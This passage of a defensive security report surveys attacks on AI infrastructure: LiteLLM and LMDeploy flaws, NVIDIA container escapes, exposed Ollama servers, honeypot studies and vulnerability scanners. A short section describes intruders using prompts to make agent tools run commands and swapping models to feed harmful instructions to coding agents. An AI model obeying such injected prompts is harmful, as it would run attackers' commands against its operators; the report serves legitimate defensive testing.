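The attacker clearly wanted credentials, but it is less clear whether a real server would have returned them. A failed download can reveal whether a port is open, but the credentials would go to LMDeploy's image loader, and Sysdig doesn't show them reaching the caller.

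No exploit code was public at the time. The advisory named the faulty file and the missing check, and Sysdig argues that a language model could turn such a description into a working attack. Sysdig presents no evidence that this attacker used a language model. One attacker on one honeypot is a small sample, but it shows that an operator who updates once a month can patch weeks after attacks begin.

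For AWS, Sysdig's main advice besides updating is to require IMDSv2, a version of the metadata service that gives credentials only to callers with a session token. An image link can't get the token because it can only make the server fetch something, and obtaining the token takes a different type of request. To test LMDeploy's own check, a tester can reuse the decoy service from the MLflow webhook tests, including the redirect and the hostname whose address changes.

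### A break-in at a gateway

An attacker who takes over an inference server gets the models and data on it, plus whatever its cloud account can reach. Taking over a gateway also gives them the keys for every outside provider, the virtual keys the gateway issues to the organisation's own applications, and those applications' prompts and replies.

In August, Microsoft (2026) published its investigation of a break-in at a LiteLLM gateway. The attackers probably got in through the feature that connects models to outside tools using the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Some of these tools run as programs on the gateway's machine, and LiteLLM had routes for testing their settings. A user could put a command in those settings, and the gateway would run it (CVE-2026-42271).

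The test routes required a login, but a flaw in Starlette, the underlying web framework, could let outsiders bypass it in some configurations (CVE-2026-48710). The security company Brandefense lists CVSS scores of 8.8 for the command flaw and 6.5 for the Starlette flaw. As with Triton, neither score is in the critical range, but the two flaws together let an outsider run commands. Microsoft is highly confident that the attackers entered through the exposed gateway, but says only that the evidence is consistent with these two flaws.

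Once inside, the attackers read the gateway's environment variables, which included providers' keys, the LiteLLM master key and the address and password of the gateway's database. They used the password to copy the tables of models and virtual keys. If the operator had set no separate secret, they could also have used the master key to decrypt the providers' keys in those tables, but Microsoft doesn't say whether the attackers did this.

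The attackers also installed a cryptocurrency miner and removed rival miners' scheduled tasks. To keep their access, they added an SSH key to a service account, named their programs after ordinary system services and marked files to make them hard to delete. Updating LiteLLM would have blocked the original point of entry but would not have removed any of these changes. The operator also had to replace the providers' keys, the virtual keys and the database password.

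Replacing keys before removing an attacker's code can expose the new keys too, as another of Microsoft's cases shows. Attackers who broke into RAGFlow, a system that lets language models search an organisation's documents, altered the code that saves providers' keys so that it also sent the attackers a copy of each new key someone entered.

A gateway's cloud permissions can be useful even to an attacker who finds no keys. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the security company Darktrace noticed cryptocurrency mining on a LiteLLM machine in June. The machine had permission to use Amazon Bedrock, a service that hosts many companies' models. An intruder might have been able to call those models through the machine's account, though the report describes only mining.

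Microsoft advises operators to protect gateways as carefully as their most sensitive password stores. Giving each team its own virtual key with a spending limit reduces what a thief can do with a stolen key. A firewall that lets the gateway contact only its providers and a few necessary services would have made it harder for the attackers to send out what they had copied.

### Other ways into LiteLLM

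Researchers found several more LiteLLM flaws in 2026, which differ in the access an attacker needs.

| Flaw | What the attacker needs | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42208 | Network access | Read the database and perhaps change it |
| CVE-2026-59822 | Network access | Use tools that the operator has opened to all users |
| CVE-2026-145672 | Network access | Read files |
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any account | Change the gateway's settings and run code |
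| CVE-2026-59823 | Any account | Redirect the gateway's requests and obtain providers' keys |
| CVE-2026-59821 | Administrator rights | Run commands with full control of the gateway's container or machine |

The first of these was in the login check. According to Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208*, LiteLLM put the key a caller supplied directly into the text of a database query, so an outsider could send database instructions in place of a key. Version 1.83.7 keeps the key separate from the query.

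The MCP route had a different problem, which *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) traces to the route accepting two kinds of credential. These are LiteLLM's own keys and tokens that it passes on to outside services such as GitHub. If a token failed the check for LiteLLM keys, the code treated it as a token for an outside service and let the caller in, even if it was random text. Wiz, where Shriki works, recorded attacks on its honeypots, and CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalog.

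Some flaws that require an account are easier to exploit than they appear. CVE-2026-59821 involves guardrails, which are checks on prompts and replies that administrators can write as Python code. A gateway with no login configured treated every visitor as an administrator. Shriki found that almost a tenth of public gateways either had no login or accepted the example key from LiteLLM's documentation.

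*Warning Over High-Risk Vulnerabilities in Widely Used LLM Gateway Tool* (Palmer, 2026) reports two flaws that any account holder could exploit. The security company Check Point found them, and version 1.83.9 fixes both. Check Point advises operators to test whether limited roles actually restrict what users can do. A tester can call every administrative route on the bank's staging gateway with an ordinary virtual key, then call every route with an invalid key.

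OffSeq's *BerriAI LiteLLM before 1.103.10…* (2026) describes the newest flaw, CVE-2026-145672, published on 6 December. It lets outsiders read files and has a CVSS score of 10.0. VulnCheck, which assigned the score, rated the harm to integrity and availability as high even though reading a file changes nothing, presumably because an attacker could find a master key in a file and use it. As of that morning, OffSeq knew of no attacks, and fixes were available for four release series.

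### Malicious updates

Installing the latest version can itself introduce malicious code. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, someone uploaded malicious LiteLLM packages to PyPI in March 2026. The packages appeared to contain code that collected SSH keys, cloud credentials and database passwords.

LiteLLM was attacked again on 21 October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces this attack to May, when LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a file containing the master key to a tool they used to run coding agents. They removed the file and noted that the key should be revoked, but never revoked it. In October, an attacker used the key to enter the tool and found a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation.

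With that token, the attacker stole two engineers' tokens and pointed the release process at malicious code. Normally, an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office has to approve each release, but LiteLLM had relaxed the rule that week to release fixes faster. The attacker could therefore start the release as one person and approve it as another. Wang thinks the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

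The malicious version was available on PyPI for about an hour and three-quarters, and as a container image for almost an hour longer. A version check during that time would have shown an infected gateway as up to date. An operator who waits a day before installing routine updates would have avoided it, but the attack on LMDeploy came less than a day after GitHub published the advisory. It therefore makes sense to delay routine updates but install urgent security fixes quickly, after checking that they came from the developers.

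### What a GPU container isolates

Operators often run inference servers and gateways in containers. Programs in a container have their own view of files, processes and the network, and Linux limits what they can do outside the container. But containers on the same machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, so they are a weaker barrier than virtual machines, which each have their own kernel.

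A container can't normally use the host machine's GPU. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives it access by adding the GPU and its driver files as the container starts. The toolkit does this from the host, when some of the container's restrictions are not yet in force. It also has to handle files from the image the container starts from, and an attacker may have built that image.

Wiz found a way to exploit this (CVE-2024-0132). The toolkit looks for driver libraries in one of the image's folders and mounts them in another, so they appear in both. It checks that every path stays inside the container before mounting anything, then mounts the items one by one.

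Wiz's researchers built an image with two items for the toolkit to mount. Mounting the first replaced the contents of a folder that the toolkit had just checked. This turned the second item, which had been an ordinary file during the check, into a link to the root of the host's file system. The toolkit followed the link and mounted the host's files inside the container. MLflow's webhooks had the same kind of time-of-check to time-of-use flaw, because a hostname could resolve to a different address after MLflow had approved it.

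The mounted files were read-only, but the researchers could still send commands to Docker, the program that starts containers on the host. They used it to start a container with full privileges, which gave them control of the host.

This matters most to companies that run their customers' container images. Two of the Wiz researchers, Ben-Sasson and Riancho, tried the flaw on two such services. On Replicate, which lets customers upload models packaged as containers, they escaped from their own container and found the password to a central queue that carried many customers' requests. An attacker could potentially have used it to read or interfere with other people's prompts and the models' answers. On DigitalOcean's Paperspace, they found credentials that gave access to a cluster of more than 700 machines and to customers' secrets, source code and models. They reported both problems to the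 companies.

The researchers conclude that containers should not be the only barrier between customers. They recommend virtual machines and gVisor, Google's software for isolating containers more strictly. According to Wiz's technical account, however, the toolkit could also mount the host's files inside a gVisor container, although the last step through Docker needed changes on some systems. A virtual machine for each customer is therefore the safer of the two recommendations.

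A service that accepts models instead of whole images can have a similar problem. JFrog says Seldon Core turns a model into a Docker image and deploys it. According to a report on Vulners, JFrog found that a malicious model uploaded to Seldon Core's inference server could lead to a container escape and give access to other users' models and datasets. Even without an escape, the malicious model could alter other models in its container. With one, it could also reach whatever else the host and its cloud account can access.

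### Repairs to NVIDIA's toolkit

NVIDIA has had to repair the toolkit's isolation several times since.

| Flaw | Cause | Version with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | A mount could change a folder after the check | 1.16.2 |
| CVE-2025-23359 | The first repair was incomplete | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | A privileged program took settings from the image | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | Another gap between check and use | 1.19.1 |

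The security company Trend Micro found that version 1.17.4 of the toolkit, which contains the second fix, is still exploitable if the operator has turned on a particular feature. A tester therefore needs to check the toolkit's configuration as well as its version.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains the third flaw, which has a CVSS score of 9.0. When a container starts, the toolkit runs a setup program on the host with full privileges. This program inherited environment variables from the image, including one that makes Linux load a chosen library into a program before it runs. An attacker could put a malicious library in the image and set the variable to point to it, and the host would then run the library's code. Wiz built such an image with three lines of instructions. Operators who can't upgrade can turn off the setup program.

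OffSeq and Red Hat disagree about whether the newest flaw in the table has a fix. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.5 and reports no known attacks as of mid-November. It lists no fixed version and suggests waiting for an official fix. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* states that version 1.19.1, which Red Hat ships, contains the fix.

More container escapes may follow. huntr lists several reports on *nvidia-container-toolkit* from March and May 2026, but marks them as pending or as duplicates of earlier reports. The pending reports may be wrong, and the duplicates may describe flaws that NVIDIA has already fixed.

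A scan from the internet won't find these flaws, because the attack arrives in a container image and the host need not accept outside connections. Wiz advises operators to update machines that run images from outside sources first. At the bank, that could include a training machine where data scientists try out public images, even if it is behind the same firewall as the bank's other machines. To test for the third flaw, a tester can start a staging container from an image whose settings point to a harmless library that writes a marker file, then check that the file does not appear on the host.

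## Exposed services: how they are counted and who attacks them

A scan from the internet can find a tracking server, cluster or gateway that responds to outside requests, but it can't see inside a container image. Security researchers call any service that responds to outside requests exposed, whether or not it has a flaw. Many counts of exposed AI systems rely on little more than an open port and a recognisable web page, so they don't show that attackers could get into all of them, or already have, as headlines can suggest.

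### How a scan recognises a product

Companies such as Censys, Shodan and FOFA connect to public internet addresses, record the replies and let customers search them. To count exposed instances of one product, a researcher needs a fingerprint, a set of details that distinguishes the product's replies from those of other software.

Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, built fingerprints for 15 programs used with language models, then searched FOFA for them. Ollama, a popular program for running language models on one's own computer, normally uses port 11434, and its reply contains the words "Ollama is running". The researchers searched for vLLM by port 8000 and a page title containing the product's name. Other clues include a site's icon and the routes it offers. They tested the searches on known installations, checked some results by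 hand, and found 320,102 services in April 2025.

A fingerprint can miss servers. The search for vLLM, for example, would not find a copy on another port or behind a proxy that shows its own page. A fingerprint can also match the wrong servers, such as honeypots that imitate the product's replies.

The total also depends on what the researcher counts. Hou and colleagues counted services, and one address can host many. They found 6,206 under a single domain name, all on two addresses. Censys counts addresses, so it would count this cluster as two at most. Hou and colleagues attribute such clusters to automated hosting that reuses the same template, but a honeypot that imitates many services would look much the same.

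Censys scans every public IPv4 address, whereas the security company Intruder searched the public logs of website certificates for names beginning with "ai", "llm" and similar terms. Intruder's method can find sites that share an address with others, but only if their names begin with one of these terms. More than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain name, and Intruder's method would miss servers like these.

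### Four claims about an exposed server

Suppose a scan finds an MLflow page at one of a bank's public addresses. The page shows only that the server is reachable. A tester can check whether it is unauthenticated by sending a request that should need a login, without credentials, and seeing whether the server carries it out. Checking whether it is vulnerable requires testing for the unsafe behavior itself or comparing the server's version number with a list of vulnerable versions, which is easier but less reliable. Checking whether it is compromised requires looking for traces of an intruder, most of which are visible only from inside.

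These properties don't always go together. MLflow servers with the login turned on were still vulnerable through the FastAPI routes. Attackers can also misuse a server that has no known flaw. Sysdig describes an intruder who connected an attack tool to an open Ollama server. The intruder didn't need to exploit a CVE because Ollama doesn't require credentials by default.

Developers may also define "vulnerable" narrowly. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (2026), LiteLLM's security policy excludes attacks that depend on a setup mistake, such as not setting a master key. By that standard, a gateway that gives every visitor administrator rights through such a mistake does not count as vulnerable.

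*The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that researchers at Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, only 2% of which had an HTTP authentication gate. The other 98% were not necessarily open to anyone. Many products have their own login form, which the server sends as an ordinary web page, so a check for an HTTP-level login would probably miss it. The share open to anyone can be much smaller. Hou and colleagues found 37,242 copies of Open WebUI, a chat page for language models, but when they sent requests without credentials to 381 of them, only two answered.

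### What Censys counted

The most widely reported count comes from Censys and covers 44 products. Censys found AI-related software on 164,088 addresses in October 2025 and on 267,915 in July 2026, an increase of 63% in nine months (Pogorelec, 2026, *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*).

Most of these addresses don't run software for training, storing or serving models. n8n, a tool that connects applications, databases and AI models to automate office tasks, accounts for 113,926 of them, or 43%. *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reports that about 54,000 more are control panels for OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own machines. Together, the two products make up about 63% of the total, assuming few addresses run both. The other 42 products, some of which are also tools for building agents, account for the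 remaining 100,000 or so.

OpenClaw also accounts for much of the growth. Without its control panels, the total would have grown by about 30% instead of 63%. None of these panels existed when Censys made its October count, because the first version of OpenClaw with a control panel came out on 5 January 2026. The number of panels can also rise and fall quickly. Censys saw two on 11 January and 85,478 on 7 April, but the later figure was about 54,000. The overall increase is therefore weak evidence that more organisations are exposing tracking servers or training clusters.

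In an earlier preview, Censys (2026) counted more addresses, about 183,000 in October and more than 294,000 in July, across 43 products. The final count includes one more product but about a tenth fewer addresses in both months. The October figure fell too, so servers closing over the summer can't explain the difference. Censys corrected the preview in August, but only to remove devices it had wrongly counted as industrial control systems, a separate part of the study.

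The most likely explanation is that Censys changed how it identifies AI software, perhaps by removing honeypots or false matches. The growth rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%, so it seems to depend less on the method than the totals do.

According to the preview, the number of exposed LiteLLM servers nearly doubled over the same nine months, and the number for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, grew by 169%. These rates come from the earlier method, and some of the new LiteLLM servers may be honeypots.

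Censys also checked n8n servers for vulnerable versions and could read the version number on 89% of them (Hinton, 2026, *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical*). Of those, 76% (76,991 servers) ran a release affected by at least one flaw with a CVSS score of 9.0 or more. Some of these flaws need particular settings to work, but excluding them lowers the share only to 75.9%.

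This is still a version check, so it can't show whether an outsider could reach the faulty code. Sabin notes that the findings don't establish that attackers could exploit these servers. About two-thirds of the n8n servers exposed the program's own port directly. The rest may have been behind a proxy that blocks some attacks.

### How many Ray and vLLM servers are exposed?

In April 2025, Hou and colleagues found 6,077 vLLM servers and 365 copies of Ray's model server, Ray Serve. They did not include MLflow or Triton among their 15 programs.

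In November 2025, Oligo Security counted more than 200,000 exposed Ray servers, some of them honeypots, far more than the 365 copies of Ray Serve that Hou and colleagues found. The smaller count doesn't disprove the larger one, because Hou and colleagues searched for a particular page title on port 8000, and a cluster can expose its dashboard and job interface without running Ray Serve.

Censys's total is a better comparison. A month before Oligo's report, Censys found 44 AI products on a total of 164,088 addresses, fewer than Oligo's figure for Ray alone. If Ray is one of the 44, both counts can be right only if Oligo counted many servers more than once or included many honeypots. If Ray isn't on the list, the counts don't directly contradict each other, but Oligo's figure would still mean that Ray had more exposed servers than n8n had in July 2026, which seems unlikely for software that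 mainly runs computing clusters.

Honeypots can greatly distort a count, as they probably did for LiteLLM. According to The Hacker News, Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways in February 2026 and more than 85,000 in August. Wiz thinks most of the August gateways were honeypots or test systems, and that the two figures can't be compared.

Oligo's figure is therefore better treated as an upper limit than as an estimate. Sending a test job to each server, as ShadowRay's attackers did, is more accurate, but researchers can't easily do this because they would be running commands on strangers' machines.

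### Studies that sent requests

Hou and colleagues identified the product each server ran, then tested how servers responded. They took a random sample of each product's servers, large enough for a 5% margin of error, and sent requests without credentials to the routes listed in the product's documentation.

| Product | Servers found | Servers sampled | Servers that answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
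| Jupyter Notebook | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (2.8%) |
| Ray Serve | 365 | 188 | 1 (0.5%) |

If the vLLM sample is representative, about 170 of the 6,077 servers would have answered an unauthenticated request, though sampling error means the number could be anywhere from about 90 to 300. The others may have required a key, gone offline since FOFA recorded them, or never been vLLM servers. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so the low rate doesn't prove that the servers were secure.

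The results for individual routes also need caution. Three-quarters of the Ollama servers answered a request for their list of models, but only 2% answered a request for their version number. Hou and colleagues take the 2% figure as a sign that operators had restricted the version route. That would be an odd choice, since Ollama has no login for either route and two-thirds of the servers left open the ability to download models, which is more sensitive than the version number. A fault in the test could also explain the low figure.

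Wiz tried the example administrator key from LiteLLM's setup guide on the 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that Shodan listed in February 2026. The key worked on 294 of them, or 9.6%. On 191 of those, the operator had set no key, so the gateway would have accepted any value, and the other 103 still used the example key.

This is good evidence about access because an accepted key shows how the server behaves, whatever its version. It doesn't show how many of the 294 held real providers' keys. Some may have been honeypots, which often accept the example key on purpose. The sample also left out gateways that Shodan couldn't recognise. The rate may have fallen since, because from version 1.82.0 a gateway without a key no longer gives every visitor administrator rights.

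In Wiz's tests, someone with the administrator key could also obtain the cloud credentials of the gateway's machine. LiteLLM lets administrators create a route that forwards requests to any address, including the cloud metadata service. IMDSv2 should stop the forged image links used against LMDeploy, but it doesn't stop this method because the gateway can pass on the extra information that IMDSv2 requires. The Hacker News knows of no real attack that used this method.

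*Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes a scan on 10 November 2026 in which Rapid7 checked the model lists of 7,675 open Ollama servers for traces of intruders. When a stranger makes an Ollama server download or create a model, the model's name appears in that list. Rapid7 found one or more signs of outside access on 4,209 servers (54.8%).

| Sign in the model list | Servers |
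|---|---|
| Names that looked like markers, some containing the server's own address | 3,091 |
| Models downloaded from a bare numeric address | 1,817 |
| Models downloaded through free tunnels or temporary registries | 1,721 |
| Names of well-known commercial models, probably given to small models | 1,190 |
| Encoded paths to files such as the system's password file | 55 |

The first three signs suggest that someone was testing whether the server would follow instructions and connect to outside addresses. Some markers dated from June and were still there in November, so the owners had probably not looked at their model lists for months. The last sign is more worrying because someone had tried to reach files containing passwords, cloud settings or other secrets on those 55 servers. The method was similar to one that exploits an Ollama flaw fixed in version 0.1.34. Rapid7 didn't know which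 versions the servers ran or whether the attempts had worked.

These servers can fairly be called "compromised" in the sense that an outsider changed them, but that doesn't show that outsiders ran commands on 4,209 machines or stole data from them. Researchers may have left some of the markers. A clean list doesn't prove that a server is safe either, because an intruder can delete the entries.

Rapid7 also found that 79% of the servers listed models that run in Ollama's paid cloud service. If the owner had logged the server in to that service, strangers could use the models at the owner's expense. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it couldn't tell how many servers were logged in.

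Most of these servers' owners must have opened them to the internet, since a normal Ollama installation accepts connections only from its own machine. (Hou and colleagues wrongly describe Ollama as public by default.) Some may have done so unknowingly, because Ollama's example Docker command makes the port reachable from other machines. Blocking the port with ufw, a common Linux firewall tool, doesn't help because Docker sends the traffic around the firewall. An engineer at the bank can check by requesting the model list from a different network, such as a phone's mobile connection. A reply means that the server is open, but the lack of a reply doesn't prove that it's closed, because it may be reachable through another port, a proxy or IPv6.

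### Why the Ollama counts disagree

Hou and colleagues' figures imply about 125,000 open Ollama servers in April 2025, and Rapid7's scan found 7,675 in November 2026. SentinelOne and Censys saw 175,000 Ollama hosts over 293 days in their study *Silent Brothers*, but 23,000 of them accounted for most of the activity, according to SecurityWeek's *175,000 Exposed Ollama Hosts Could Enable LLM Abuse*.

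The length of the study explains part of the gap. A computer that was open for one afternoon counts as much towards the 175,000 as one that stayed open for months, and a home computer may be counted several times if its internet provider changes its address. A one-day scan finds only the servers running at the time. The 23,000 persistent hosts are therefore a better guide to how many servers attackers could find on a typical day.

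Honeypots probably explain some of the remaining difference between the counts. Ransomfeed's *I server Ollama esposti mostrano segni di attività non autorizzate* reports Rapid7's warning that counts of exposed servers should exclude likely honeypots. If Rapid7 excluded them, its figure would be lower than one that included every server with a matching fingerprint. Any honeypots left in would also raise the 54.8% share, because they attract intruders.

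The counts don't show that the number of open Ollama servers fell by more than 90% in 19 months. Measuring a trend would require repeating the same scan with the same filter, as Censys did for its total.

### Who contacts exposed servers

Honeypots provide most of the public evidence about attackers. Researchers can learn more from a honeypot that contains more of the real product. A decoy that only sends prepared replies can record the first request but not what an intruder would have done after getting in.

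GreyNoise (2026), a company that monitors internet scanning, recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026. Two IP addresses accounted for 80,469 of these, all in the 11 days from 28 December. The attackers using them tried more than 73 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and asked harmless questions such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise thinks they were looking for badly configured gateways that would give them free use of paid models.

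Simple questions, possibly from a single operator, made up 88% of the sessions. GreyNoise considers the operator a professional attacker building a list of targets, because both IP addresses had been used to exploit other flaws, more than 200 in all. That history is fair evidence of bad intent, although someone else may have rented the addresses earlier. The honeypots couldn't show whether the operator ever used the list.

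GreyNoise also recorded a campaign from 62 IP addresses in 27 countries. The senders tested for SSRF by telling Ollama to download a model from an address they were monitoring. GreyNoise thinks the senders were probably security researchers or bug bounty hunters, though it found the scale and the peak over Christmas suspicious. Zenity's *Threat Actors Are Using Ollama's Model Downloader as a Server-Side Weapon* (2026) reports the same activity on separate honeypots in spring 2026 but attributes it to attackers.

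The request looks the same whoever sends it, so the honeypot data can't settle this disagreement. Such requests could also have left many of the traces that Rapid7 found, particularly the models downloaded from bare numeric addresses. If so, Rapid7's 54.8% includes an unknown number of servers that only researchers had accessed.

A newer study, Lenhard's *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (2026), found a similar pattern. It describes 14 decoys that the fraud-detection company Vectoral put online in late October to imitate LiteLLM, vLLM and Ollama servers that anyone could use. In four weeks, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. About three-quarters of the requests were only for model lists, version numbers or server status, and only about 6% of the addresses ever requested generated text. Zenity's *Scanning for AI* (2026) also found that callers mostly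 checked whether a server was running and which models it had.

Some of Vectoral's visitors tested whether a real model was answering. The most common test was a riddle about a farmer's sheep, with different numbers each time so that a prepared answer would be wrong. Visitors who run such tests can avoid simple decoys, so studies that use these decoys may miss the more careful attackers.

About 40 requests tried to create a model from a system file, such as the one that stores password hashes. These requests match the encoded paths that Rapid7 found on 55 real servers. Other visitors tried to replace a decoy's model. On a real server, the replacement could send harmful instructions to any program that acts on the model's answers, such as a coding agent on a developer's computer.

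Attackers can also use an open server against other targets. Zenity's *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026) describes three operators who used open Ollama and LiteLLM honeypots as the language-model backend for their own hacking tools. With a real server, the owner would pay for the computing, and the attackers would be harder to trace than if they had used a commercial account.

### What attackers did after getting in

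Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* covers later stages of an attack because its honeypots let intruders run commands. The honeypots included LiteLLM, Ollama, several tools for building agents, and ChromaDB, a database for AI applications.

Attackers exploited the same command flaw in LiteLLM as in the break-in that Gund and Maniath investigated for Microsoft (*When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, 2026). They installed a cryptocurrency miner and sent back a valid reply, so LiteLLM's connection test appeared to succeed. They then deleted the installation files while the miner kept running in memory. A search of the disk would have found little, but an operator who monitored new processes could have seen the gateway start an unfamiliar program.

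The attackers also knew the software well. LiteLLM's master key was not in a file on the honeypot, so they read it from the running program's memory. On another honeypot, they hid a miner in a folder with the same name as the settings folder of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. An administrator might well ignore such a folder on a machine used for AI work.

Intruders tried to break into agent tools through prompts. They apparently told the agent to run a command that looked up a hostname they were monitoring, which would confirm that it had obeyed. After successful tests, they downloaded further instructions and installed cryptocurrency miners. Wiz saw the commands the agents started but did not capture the prompts, so its example prompt is a reconstruction.

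Wiz doesn't give the number of honeypots, sessions or attackers, so its study shows that these attacks happen and how they work, but not how common they are or whether one group was behind several of them. A honeypot also has no customers or valuable data, so it can't show how much a real organisation would lose. Investigations such as Microsoft's are better evidence of those losses, but few companies publish them.

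Wiz advises operators to treat any server that is open to the internet without a login as compromised. This is a sensible response to finding an exposed server, but Rapid7's results don't show that all such servers are compromised. They include 3,466 open Ollama servers with no visible trace of outsiders. If the bank finds that one of its own servers has been open, it still can't rely on a clean model list, and replacing the credentials stored there will usually be less trouble than missing a compromise.

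## Exploit collections and scanners: what they send and what they can miss

An operator can test whether an exposed server is also vulnerable by sending it the requests an attacker would send. Writing these requests takes skill, so researchers publish ready-made ones, and scanners send many of them in turn. But most scanners test only for flaws that someone has already written a check for, and they can misinterpret a server's reply.

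### Protect AI's ai-exploits repository

Protect AI created ai-exploits, a public collection, after Ray's maintainers classed Protect AI's reports on Ray as informational. Protect AI still thought operators were at risk and wanted to give them a free way to test their own systems.

Other entries came from huntr, Protect AI's bug bounty programme. A researcher reports a flaw there, the software's developers fix it, and Protect AI turns the finding into tools that anyone can run. In one release, Protect AI added tools for BentoML, which packages and serves models; Gradio, which puts a web page in front of a model; and FastAPI, the framework behind MLflow's newer routes.

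| Product | Cause of the flaw | What an outsider could do |
|---|---|---|
| BentoML | The server unpickled data from requests | Run commands with a single request |
| Gradio | The server did not filter part of a request | Read files such as SSH keys and cloud credentials |
| FastAPI | The server checked a header with a text pattern that some inputs made very slow | Stop the server with a handful of small requests |

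The repository groups its entries by product. According to SourcePulse's summary of the project, *ai-exploits*, the entries contain Metasploit modules, Nuclei templates and cross-site request forgery (CSRF) pages.

Metasploit is a program for carrying out attacks, and each module contains one attack. The BentoML module, for example, exploits the unpickling flaw. Protect AI intended the modules for red teams, which imitate attackers and can use them to find out how much damage a flaw allows. Nuclei is a scanner from ProjectDiscovery. Its templates are for blue teams, which defend an organisation's systems and mainly need to know which servers have a given flaw.

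A forged-request page makes a visitor's browser send a request to another server, an attack known as cross-site request forgery. A tester can use the page to check tools that a data scientist's browser can reach but outsiders can't reach directly, such as a copy of Ray on her laptop.

Protect AI also included a script for Nmap, a program that lists which machines on a network answer and on which ports. The script looks for AI tools that might be vulnerable, so it helps build an inventory but doesn't confirm a flaw. A tester at the bank might use it to find a forgotten BentoML server, run the template to check whether the server has the flaw, and then run the module on a staging copy to see what an attacker could reach. The FastAPI module needs particular care because a successful attack stops the server.

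### Flaws disclosed after October 2024

Protect AI promised to update the repository every month, but in March 2026 the company's GitHub page still listed the last update as 23 October 2024. A month later, SourcePulse rated the project inactive. Palo Alto Networks (2025) completed its purchase of Protect AI on 22 July 2025, when the repository had already gone nine months without an update. Protect AI had also begun to offer the tools through Sightline, its vulnerability database, so the work may have moved there.

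Unless someone has revived the repository since, it has no tests for the flaws disclosed in 2025 and 2026. These include the attack on Ray through a developer's browser, which OSV's *PYSEC-2026-520* (2026) scores at 9.4, and MLflow's routes without a login, file-reading flaw in prompt entries and webhook flaws. The chain of flaws in Triton and the 2026 flaws in LMDeploy and LiteLLM are also too recent for the repository to cover.

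An MLflow 3.9.0 server could therefore pass every test in the collection and still let an outsider read its files. The older entries are useful for finding servers that nobody has updated in years. The attack on Ray's job interface may still work on newer clusters that run without a login.

The general collections for Metasploit and Nuclei include newer tests. Rapid7's *Ray Dashboard logs API path traversal* describes a Metasploit module for a flaw that lets outsiders list and read files through Ray's dashboard in versions up to 2.56.0. ProjectDiscovery's Nuclei library has templates for several of MLflow's 2026 flaws, including *MLflow Job API* (2026) for the job routes and *MLflow <= 3.9.0* (2026) for the prompt flaw. According to ProjectDiscovery's *Nuclei Templates* (2026), contributors added 226 templates covering 123 CVEs in April 2026, so a team that had not updated its templates since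 March would have missed all of them.

### How a scanner template reaches a verdict

A scanner template is a short text file that specifies the request to send and the reply that indicates a flaw. For example, a tester at the bank might use one to check an MLflow server for CVE-2026-2652, the missing login on its FastAPI routes.

A scanner may first check what software a server runs, a step called fingerprinting, to avoid sending MLflow requests to servers that run something else. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this step in AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source scanner from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Its fingerprint rules can examine a page's text, its headers, the site's icon or a hash of the whole reply. Most rules only look for a piece of text, such as the product's name in the page title.

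The scanner then sends the template's request. According to CrowdSec, the public Nuclei template for this flaw contains a request for the list of jobs, sent without credentials. The scanner checks the reply against a matching rule. It reports the flaw if the server returns a list of jobs and reports nothing if the server refuses.

The report usually includes a severity rating that the template's author wrote into the file. The scanner does not assess how serious the flaw is on the server it is testing, so it would give the same rating to a server that lets outsiders run a dangerous job and to one where job execution is off.

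The scanner can also detect a real exposure but report the wrong cause. If the operator never turned on MLflow's login, the server returns the job list to anyone who requests it. The scanner then reports CVE-2026-2652, although that flaw concerns servers with the login on. Upgrading MLflow will not clear the warning, because the server still has no login.

Small details in a template can make a scanner miss a flaw or raise a false alarm. *Nuclei Templates* (zabuqasem, 2026) describes several corrections from April 2026. One template sometimes missed a flaw in an online-course plugin because the database had saved the answer to an earlier query, so the template now adds random text to make each query new. Another tried default passwords on the web server Tomcat in an order that could trigger a lockout, after which even a correct password might fail. Others, which looked for leaked credentials,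 matched text too loosely and flagged harmless pages.

### Version checks and behaviour checks

The template for the job list is a behaviour check, because it tests whether the server behaves unsafely. A version check compares the server's version number with a list of affected versions. It can't crash the server or change its data, and one version number is enough to check for many flaws. However, it works only if the scanner reads the number correctly and the list of affected versions is accurate.

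Reading the version number can be difficult. AI-Infra-Guard needs a special program to do it for MLflow. The program downloads the home page, finds the name of a script file in it, downloads that file and looks for the version near a known piece of text. If MLflow's developers rearrange the file, the scanner may still identify MLflow but not its version. It then reports every MLflow flaw in its database to avoid missing one, so a fully updated server could get a long list of warnings.

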